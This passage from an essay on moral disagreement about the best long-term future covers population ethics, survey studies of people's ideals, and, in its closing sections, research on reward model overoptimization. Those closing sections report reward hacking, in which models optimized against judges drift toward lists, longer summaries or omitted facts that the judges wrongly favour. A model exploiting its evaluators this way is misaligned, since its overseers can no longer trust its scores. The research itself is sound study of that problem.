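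Their agreement resembles the ones Sunstein describes among judges. The signatories include supporters of different theories, who agreed on how much weight one intuition should carry without agreeing on which population is best. An agent that had to choose between A and B would learn from the statement only that the repugnance of B isn't decisive.

### Copies of the best life

On the value of variety, existing moral theories agree with each other more than they seem to agree with ordinary people. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill wrote while working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, people lead excellent lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but almost all prominent theories include two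 principles that imply Homogeneity is better.

The proof starts by raising everyone in Variety to the wellbeing of its best-off member. The new world is better than Variety under the principle that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. A second principle is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. This is true of the new world and Homogeneity, so Homogeneity is also better than Variety.

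A civilization that could run minds on computers might have to choose between these worlds, though no government ever has. On most moral theories, it should find the life that produces the most value per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible. Hedonists and objective list theorists would still disagree about which life to copy.

MacAskill instead lets the value of similar experiences level off. He pictures the possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel with lights above it. Each good experience brightens its own spot and the area around it, but by less and less as the spot approaches its maximum brightness. The best future lights up as much of the wheel as possible.

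The Saturation View and the total view have nearly the same practical implications when there are few similar experiences, because each experience adds almost its full value. The two views wouldn't differ on any choice that anyone makes today. Suppose n similar experiences are worth n on the total view and 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000)) on the Saturation View. A thousand experiences are then worth 1,000 on the total view and about 999.5 on the Saturation View. A billion experiences are worth a billion on the total view but only about a million on the Saturation View.

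Commenting on MacAskill's forum post, Tobias Häberli objected that, on this view, one more person's torture would hardly matter if enough similar torture already existed elsewhere. Paolo Lammens argued that people prefer Variety only because they can't help imagining that life in Homogeneity would be boring, although the example rules this out. Lammens also called it ad hoc to assume that lives barely worth living can light only a small part of the wheel, an assumption the view needs in order to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill admits choosing the structure for its results. He clearly fitted the theory to his intuitions, and people with different intuitions could fit a different theory.

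### The common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of this would matter in a future that nearly everyone today would welcome. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

This future still has a serious flaw on many moral views. On the total view, it is far too small, because the same civilization could have filled other galaxies with happy lives. On some religious and conservative views, wealth and freedom may have destroyed the traditions that made life worthwhile. The description also leaves out details that matter morally. If the digital minds are well treated but belong to other people, someone who thinks owning a mind is wrong will consider this slavery on a vast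 scale. If they can vote and outnumber humans, someone who cares especially about human values may think nearly everything that matters has been lost. Settling other star systems could be a great achievement, or it could destroy places that should have remained nature reserves forever.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure such losses with gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. If someone considers getting a particular future for sure exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible one and a 70% chance of extinction, that future's value is 0.3. They call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5.

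By this measure, the common-sense utopia does not obviously fall short. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they would intuitively much prefer it to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, which implies that its value is well above 0.1. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken and give two main arguments.

### Multiplying instead of adding

One argument is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, much as severe depression can ruin the life of someone with money, friends and good health. This would make sense if the value of a future came from multiplying several factors together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity.

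In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Only about 1.5% score above half that level, 0.24. Each factor still averages 0.5, so a typical future has a low overall value even though it does moderately well on each factor.

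People who multiply a future's scores on the five factors and people who average them would have trouble noticing the difference today. If all five scores stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the two methods rank futures almost identically. But they disagree when one future scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth, and another scores 0.5 on all five. Averaging ranks the first higher, by 0.8 to 0.5, while multiplying ranks the second higher because the zero makes the first worthless.

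*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model can't represent a future worse than nothing, because its factors all lie between 0 and 1. Such a future is easy to imagine; a civilization could spread suffering wildlife across the universe. The result also depends enormously on the number of factors, which is a guess. With a hundred factors, the average value would be about 10⁻³⁰.

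The factors may also be correlated, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might get the other questions right too. Moorhouse noted in the discussion of the summary that correlation can greatly improve the average future without improving any single factor on average. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would score 1/6, more than five times the score if they were independent.

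### Linear views

The other argument compares moral views by how the greatest attainable value grows with resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the greatest attainable value. The total view is roughly linear on the largest scales.

On a linear view, a mostly great future must use most of the available resources and use them in almost exactly the right way. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible if the rest stayed empty. Each region contributes separately to the total value, so there is some best arrangement of matter to repeat everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think nearly all other arrangements are far less valuable.

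Their evidence for this is suggestive at most. In wealth, city size and the benefits of health programmes, a few cases are far above the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, but a factor of two between human experiences is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy.

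If they are right, two people with linear views and different ideals are like Red and Green under the straight limit, but with far more extreme weights. If Green decides, and Red values her favourite arrangement a thousandth as much as his own, he gets 0.1% of his maximum, however large the universe is.

### Bounded views

On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, so a fairly modest future could come close to it. This would explain why the common-sense utopia seems nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are nevertheless as demanding as linear ones.

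If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a great many other civilizations, humanity's contribution is tiny by comparison. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so value still grows almost in proportion to resources over the range humanity can affect.

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Then the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose x star systems' worth of good things has a value of x/(1 + x), so that one flourishing star system gets halfway to the limit. The view could give bad things their own limit of the same size, or subtract them from the good things before applying the formula.

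| Future | Good and bad scored separately | Bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good star system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² good star systems | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²² good, 1 bad | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10²² good, 10 bad | 0.09 | 1.0 |

When the view scores good and bad separately, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to halve the value of the future. The same proportion of today's world wealth would be a few millionths of a cent. This undermines an attractive solution to moral disagreement, which is to give everybody a region of space to run as they like. If someone who holds this view considers just ten of the other regions as bad as their own is good, the future loses nearly all its value by their standards.

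Subtracting bad things first leads to a relaxed view in which many futures are mostly great. Strangely, this view implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel some number of happy galaxies, so that the whole is worth nothing, adding a single utopia around one star makes it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction if terrible futures can be much worse than the best ones are good.

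OscarD, a reader of the summary, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy galaxy would barely change the score of a huge mixed future. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest view of this type. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the sudden jump, but thought it would probably still favour near-term extinction.

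Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of futures is near-best on most plausible views. People might still reach that range by aiming for it, through reflection or trade, but Moorhouse and MacAskill treat that as a separate question. Their argument about relaxed views is weaker than their argument about linear views, because it rejects relaxed views by appealing to intuitions about millions of galaxies. Machery would distrust these intuitions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside the equally natural intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is preferable to a small chance of something better.

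### Whether all futures fit on one scale

The argument requires a numerical value for every future. Moorhouse and MacAskill get these values by assuming that, for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good, and that the ranking follows the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. They acknowledge that these assumptions are substantial and that reasonable moral views can violate them.

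*Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor equal. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Someone may be unable to rank a future of great art above or below one of great friendship, and still be unable to after learning that the art would be slightly better. If the two futures had been equal, that improvement would have made the future of art the better one.

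If many futures are on a par, there may be no single best one, and a wide variety of futures might have no better feasible alternative. The target would then be broader than Moorhouse and MacAskill think. Red and Green could also choose different futures without either making a mistake by the other's standards.

Even complete rankings don't give different theories a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is equally unsure between a linear view and two bounded ones. On these views, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, for an average of about 0.53. But that average assumes the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, which is arbitrary. They compare a cautious plan, which very probably leads to the common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The cautious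 plan wins easily on the original scale, but the riskier one wins on another scale they find plausible.

The Cosmos Institute, which trains people who build AI, rejects the idea that a theorist can calculate the best future in advance. Its *Optimization and its Discontents*, a reply to the Saturation View, argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. This is a reason to doubt that anyone has settled values about distant futures, but it doesn't show that such futures can't be judged at all, and the Institute accepts that some are much better than others.

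### Enough, and a small fraction of the best

Some people don't want as much as possible of anything. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who would consider the future great as long as her own corner of the universe is as she wants it and the rest contains nothing she finds morally repugnant. He thinks such views may be harder to defend than they look, but are "not totally doomed". Two people like this could both be satisfied in the same universe, provided neither builds what the other finds repugnant.

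Another participant in the thread doubted that the best future is a useful goal. They compared society to a ship that should keep moving towards better waters, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to an expedition looking for one small island. Theories that disagree about the best future can still agree about many of the improvements along the way. For example, hedonists and their critics would both cure the woman's back pain.

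Moorhouse also warns that expressing value as a fraction of the best makes good futures sound bleak. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. A hedonist who thinks a galaxy of ordinary human lives would waste nearly all of its potential may therefore still be delighted that it exists. The supporter of a critical level who gives a million modest lives a score of −8 million has a much more serious objection, because she would rather those lives did not exist.

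## What people say when asked about extreme outcomes

A hedonist can use hedonism to work out what to do with a galaxy, but most people have no such theory, so researchers have to ask them what they want. Psychologists have asked about perfect lives, unlimited money, enormous populations and the end of humanity. These questions go well beyond daily life, though a powerful agent would face even stranger choices.

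### Perfect lives

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys about what people would choose if nothing stood in their way. The first covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions. The second covered 27 countries and regions and used answers from 5,650 people who passed an attention check, although the abstract gives 6,239.

For five qualities, people chose a level from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", continuous pleasure, absolute freedom, complete health or unshakeable self-esteem. For intelligence, they wrote an IQ score after seeing a diagram that labelled 100 as average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. For lifespan, they could write any number of years or "forever".

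Average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness without any sadness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29% wanted to live forever.

The median lifespan people wanted with the pill varied by country and between surveys. In the second survey, it was 500 years in Spain and Peru but 100 in Japan and India. Peru's median had been only 150 in the first survey, and China's fell from about 200 to 120. If nearly half of a sample wants to live for centuries and the rest want about a hundred years, a few answers can move the median a long way.

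Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as connected and always changing, which could make unbroken happiness seem pointless to pursue. The average ideal across the five qualities was lower in holistic cultures, at 74 against 80 in the first survey and 72 against 78 in the second. With the youth pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. But after accounting for age, income and other personal details, the cultural divide explained only 3 to 4% of the remaining variation in the five ratings, so most of the disagreement was within each group of cultures.

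The surveys also asked about the ideal society, including its levels of morality, freedom, equality of opportunity and crime. Hornsey and colleagues found no reliable difference between holistic and other cultures on these questions. But in the second survey, country averages varied about as much for the ideal society as for people's own ideal lives. Ideals for society ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines, and ideals for people's own lives ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. These averages don't support the idea that people who want different lives still want the same kind of society.

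The estimate for society is also imprecise. The gap between the two groups was 0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.14, so the true gap could be as large as the 0.39 found for personal ideals. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may find a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life, which would make their answers noisier. Two people who both want "absolute morality" may also mean different things by it.

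### Enough money

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. Participants answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery, so that they wouldn't turn down a fortune because they disliked what it takes to earn one (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, all with the same odds.

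In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world at the time, ranged from 8% to 39% by country. Overall, it was under 25%, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity.

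Indonesia was near the top of that range, while fewer than 20% of people in the UK chose the maximum. The maximum was more popular in countries that accept inequality more readily and focus more on the group. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China is an exception, because few people there chose the maximum although the country scores high on both traits.

The list of prizes may have influenced the answers. $10 million was the fourth of eight prizes, so anyone who simply picked one near the middle would have chosen it or one next to it. This can't fully explain the answers, because many people chose the top prize and most Indians and Russians chose prizes below the middle. Repeating the survey with a list that stopped at $100 million, or started at $1 million, would show how much the list matters.

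People might also want more once they had the money. CUSP reports that economists responded to the study by citing Richard Easterlin's work on a long-running American survey as evidence that human wants are insatiable. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that this work used highly selective parts of the data.

If the answers are accurate, an agent with vast resources in a very rich world could give most people everything they asked for at little cost. Five hundred people who want $10 million each would need $5 billion in total, a twentieth of what one person who wants the maximum would take.

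But the question was about money for one's own life. A person can want a modest house for herself and also want every sick child in the world to be cured, which would cost far more. Bain found that people who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. Limited personal wants therefore don't show that someone's moral view is bounded.

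### Very large populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the questions that divide moral theories, with nine experiments on 5,776 Americans.

One study asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love while the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. Participants then said what percentage would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a later experiment used mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

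A classical utilitarian would answer just over 50% to the later question. A strict negative utilitarian would reject any world that contained suffering. The average American falls between the two friends in Carlsmith's example, closer to the classical utilitarian, but many individuals gave exactly the classical answer.

People also seem to disagree more when the feelings are stronger. In another experiment, the average required share of happy people was 65% when both happiness and suffering were mild and 72% when both were extreme. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 15 to 20 percentage points. The difference in averages is uncertain because it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the rate at which people trade mild happiness against mild suffering may not hold when both are extreme.

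The most useful experiment on moral agreement varied population size. Participants chose between two civilizations, one ten times as large as the other, whose members were all equally happy or all equally unhappy. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

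| Sizes compared | Everyone is happy | Everyone is unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.1 (1.8) | 3.0 (2.0) |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.3 (1.9) | 2.6 (1.7) |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.7 (2.0) | 2.3 (1.5) |

As the populations grew, participants agreed more about the unhappy civilizations and slightly less about the happy ones. Part of the increased agreement may come from the rating scale, because answers have less room to differ when the average is close to 1. But the pattern suggests that people could agree more about which futures with enormous populations to avoid than about which to create.

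Participants preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. On the total view, the larger happy population is always better. The researchers told participants that the civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and excluded people who rejected this. Some of the remaining participants still wrote that they were worried about crowding.

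*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, a post from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, argues from these results that the public's views support a focus on preventing futures with many miserable beings. The table gives this some support, but other answers from the same series of experiments make it hard to attribute any consistent view to the public.

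When participants named the ideal size for a civilization of unhappy people, the median answer was 100, although zero seems the obvious choice. In another experiment, participants compared two populations. The first had 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100 on a happiness scale. The second had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to prefer the second, which has a slightly better average but nearly twice as much suffering. Yet when asked in general terms, most considered it bad to add unhappy people, even ones less unhappy than the rest. Across several versions of this comparison, 35% of participants contradicted themselves in this way.

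On average, participants preferred 1,000 people at happiness level +100 to a billion at +50, but less strongly when they were asked to think long and hard than when they were asked for a gut reaction. Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of the 622 people in that experiment for not knowing that level 0 meant feeling neither good nor bad. Most of the 159 thought it meant extreme unhappiness.

People rarely refuse to answer such questions. In one experiment, fewer than 2% of participants chose the option saying that the question made no sense or that they didn't know. This shows that people are willing to give an opinion, but it doesn't show that their opinions are settled.

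### The end of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the difference between the second and third considers extinction uniquely bad, presumably because survivors could rebuild.

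They asked members of the British and American public several versions of the question. The table shows the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the usual order.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
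| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Telling people that the future will be wonderful gives them new information about what extinction would destroy, so they can change their answers without changing their values. The reminder only told participants that humanity might have a long future if it survived and would have none if it went extinct, which they presumably knew already. It still raised the British figure by 27 percentage points, so many participants must have answered the plain question without thinking about the future.

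The chance that two randomly chosen British participants would give the same answer also changed. It was 64% without further information, 50% after the reminder, and 64% after reading about the happy future. However, most of those who read about the happy future gave the opposite answer to most of those given no further information.

Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who consider reducing the risk of extinction or similar disasters the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The sample was small, and the result is unsurprising because its members had already chosen the cause. It does confirm that the people who think most about humanity's distant future are not representative of people in general.

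*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that covers both the US and China. It found that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants thought it would be bad if humanity died out within the next hundred years. With samples this small, the true difference between the countries could be around ten percentage points in either direction. In both countries, more than a fifth thought extinction would be neither good nor bad and 7 to 9% thought it would be good, so even extinction isn't a baseline that everyone rates the same way.

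How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends on what else the survey mentions. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In a further experiment, people said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it directly with other issues. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and depend little on the probabilities they state. If so, asking about priorities may predict what people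 would do better than asking about thresholds.

### Moderation or a retreat to the familiar

People may give moderate answers about happiness, lifespan and money because they really want moderation. In that case, an agent that pushed everyone's happiness to 100 would violate a value that most of them share, even though nearly all would welcome more happiness than they have now. Or they may be unable to picture the extreme and choose a number that sounds reasonable. Then their answers are weak evidence of what they would think of the extreme if they understood it.

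Far more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale should affect all qualities about equally, so it can't fully explain these answers. The difference makes sense if people thought about what the maximum would involve. Someone who never felt sad could not grieve for a friend, and many people would consider that a loss.

People's answers about health are harder to explain as a wish for moderation. Nearly two-thirds chose less than complete health, and it is hard to see what most of them thought they would lose by being completely healthy. Some may believe that illness teaches people to value health, but others probably just avoided the end of the scale.

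Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to think that habits in using rating scales didn't produce the gap between cultures. First, the gap also appeared for lifespan and IQ, where people wrote down their own numbers instead of using a scale. Second, Indonesians and Filipinos, whose countries don't count as holistic, gave some of the highest ideals for their own lives, so a general Asian preference for the middle of scales can't explain the gap. Third, the gap didn't appear in people's ideals for society, which they rated on the same scale.

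These arguments are fairly good, although the IQ gap shrank from eight points in the first survey to three in the second. But they concern only the difference between cultures. People everywhere may still choose familiar numbers, even when they answer in a blank box. An ideal lifespan of 90 is only a little above current life expectancy, and the average ideal IQ was not far from the 130 that the diagram labelled "above average".

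People may also add drawbacks that the question didn't mention. The youth pill raised the median ideal lifespan from 90 to 120, so people's apparent moderation about long life was partly a dislike of old age. Those who still declined to live forever may have expected to outlive their families. The participants who worried about crowding on several Earth-like planets were also adding a drawback. This is sensible in ordinary life, because very large amounts of anything usually do have drawbacks. An agent that could remove the drawbacks might find that people want far more than they say.

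The experience machine raises a similar problem. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many philosophers take reluctance to plug in as evidence that people want more from life than pleasant feelings. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to suppose that they had always lived in such a machine and to choose whether to stay. When he didn't describe their real life as unpleasant, about half chose to stay. Some of the usual reluctance may therefore be attachment to the life people already have, whether or not it is real.

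Even if people sincerely prefer moderation, the surveys don't show how much they would mind exceeding their ideal level, because the questions asked only what that level was. Suppose Red values happiness h at h − h²/150, which is highest at h = 75. An agent that gave him 100 would still achieve 89% of the maximum value. Another person with the same ideal might find life without sadness unbearable, but a survey would record 75 for both.

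People's wish for some sadness in their lives looks like a real preference, because it appears in many countries and there is an understandable reason for it. Their answers about populations of billions look much less settled. None of these researchers asked the same people the same question again some weeks later, which would be the most direct test.

### How little of this is cross-cultural

Only the surveys about ideal lives and lottery prizes covered many countries, and they mostly asked what people want for themselves. The experiments on large populations used only American participants. Schubert and colleagues surveyed the public only in Britain and the United States, and the comparison of Americans and Chinese included 328 people. These samples came largely from online panels, which leave out people without internet access.

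Translation could matter more here than in surveys about ordinary behaviour. People can picture a theft even when the sentence describing it is slightly odd, but a reader who has never thought about a civilization of ten billion people at +50 has only the wording to rely on. Although Hornsey and colleagues used back-translation, even a faithful translation of "absolute freedom" may bring different things to mind in Moscow and in Lima.

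None of these studies asked people to choose between futures that a powerful agent might create, such as a galaxy of identical blissful minds and a smaller world of varied human lives. They also didn't ask people from different cultures to rate each other's favourite futures. Without such ratings, we can't tell whether a difference of 20 points between South Korea and Mexico means that people in each country would be horrified by the other's ideal or would find it pleasant.

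## What happens when AI systems are optimized against similar judges

Researchers can have AI systems rate each other's favourites, which none of the surveys did with people. A reward model is an AI model that scores responses. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they chose. Developers then use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of n answers, or to train a language model to write answers that score well.

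Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are in much the same position as Mr. Red and Ms. Green. Researchers can select outputs with one, score them with the other, and gradually increase the optimization pressure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early test of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimized answers against an imitation, the fixed model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

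### Judges that differ only by chance

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a large set of judges in almost the same way. They first pretrained five language models, teaching them general language from a huge amount of text. The five had the same design and differed only in their random starting values and in which part of the text they saw. The researchers then trained each one five times as a reward model, varying only the random seed. This gave 25 judges at each of three sizes for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stick to the facts.

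On ordinary data, the 25 judges were almost equally accurate. The largest ones matched the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Judges with similar accuracy can still disagree often. Two judges that are each right 71% of the time could in principle agree on as few as 42% of the pairs, if they never made a mistake on the same pair.

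The table shows the results when one of these judges picked the best of n summaries and the researchers scored its pick using judges with different pretraining.

| Summaries to choose from | Two judges pick the same one | Expected by chance | Judge's score for its own pick | Other judges' score for that pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 1.31 | 1.16 |
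| 4 | 62% | 25% | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 40% | 6% | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 26% | 2% | 2.88 | 2.35 |

With 16 options, judges with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task, at every size. Judges that shared their pretraining agreed more often. At the largest size, they agreed on 57% of the Reddit posts.

The last two columns are much more reassuring. Compared with a random summary, which scores 0.67, the summary chosen from 64 options scored 2.21 points higher with the judge that chose it and 1.68 points higher with the others, or 76% as much. The share is also 76% with 2, 4 and 16 options. Two people whose scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.76 would show the same pattern. They should also agree on about 77% of random pairs, and the judges agreed on 78%.

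These results show no sign of the heavy-tailed disagreement that can make one person's favourite option worthless to another. But 64 options are too few to rule it out, because in the earlier example the problem appeared only at around a thousand.

### More pressure

Reinforcement learning can optimize much more strongly than picking from 64 answers, because it changes the language model itself until high-scoring answers become common. The usual penalty for straying from the original model limits this optimization, so a smaller penalty allows more of it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models under different penalties and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. These are the average scores for the Reddit summaries.

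| Penalty | Trained against the smallest judges | Trained against the largest judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.73 |

As optimization increased, the summaries got better and then much worse with the smallest judges, but kept improving over the whole range with the largest. The smallest judges were right on 65.8% of ordinary comparisons, less than six percentage points behind the largest, so a modest difference in ordinary accuracy went with a very different result under optimization.

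The largest judges may look better here than they are. The separate reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the judges, so it could make the same mistakes. A language model that had not been trained on those comparisons detected more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

The judges also agreed less with each other as training went on, particularly when the penalty was small and the judges had different pretraining. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers took five new summaries of each post and measured the correlation between the judges' rankings of them.

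### When all the judges are wrong together

If the judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Averaging helped when the scores of five separately pretrained judges were used to choose among 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The chosen summary beat the unoptimized model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% when a single judge was used.

But all five judges shared some mistakes. On the assistant task, the trained models began to write their answers as lists. When a model was trained against the average of the five judges, about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary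 with few claims contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues think the optimization led to answers unlike anything in the training data, and that all the judges extrapolated to those answers in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging those of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as good as about 1.7 independent ones. The paper also proves that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, without an outside standard. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores look the same as they would if long answers were a point better.

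### "Love" and "Freedom"

The judges in these experiments disagreed because of random seeds, so their disagreements don't resemble differences in moral outlook. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreements that do resemble them. The study used ten of the best publicly available reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every answer it could represent as a single unit of text, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model. The results therefore show which of all these answers each model scores highest.

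The same developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. One started from Google's language model Gemma, and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

The two models' preferences differ less than their top choices suggest. "LOVE" came fourth on the Llama-based model's list, scoring 3.25 against 3.36 for "freedom", a difference of less than a tenth of the standard deviation of all the scores. If the other model had chosen for both, the result would have scored almost as high with the Llama-based judge. Across all ten models, every pair of rankings was positively correlated, though some correlations were much stronger than others.

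A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this result was specific to one question. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and two word lists compiled by psychologists. One list concerns agency, meaning individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills". The other concerns communion, meaning relationships, with words like "friends" and "family". Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based judges did. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

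Like countries in the Moral Machine experiment, the judges seem to differ mostly in how much weight they give to the same things. Among the ten highest-scoring words for each Gemma-based judge, an average of five were about communion (relationships) and none were about agency (achievement). For Llama-based judges, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so they also favored relationships over achievement.

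The researchers found the same difference in the original Gemma and Llama models, before anyone had trained them as judges. To see how long it lasts, they trained their own judges from both models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Judges based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from the Gemma and Llama judges after 100,000. Another developer's Gemma- and Llama-based judges showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though that developer had used a method that may preserve more of the original model.

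### Which comparisons matter

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran an experiment like Gao's with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

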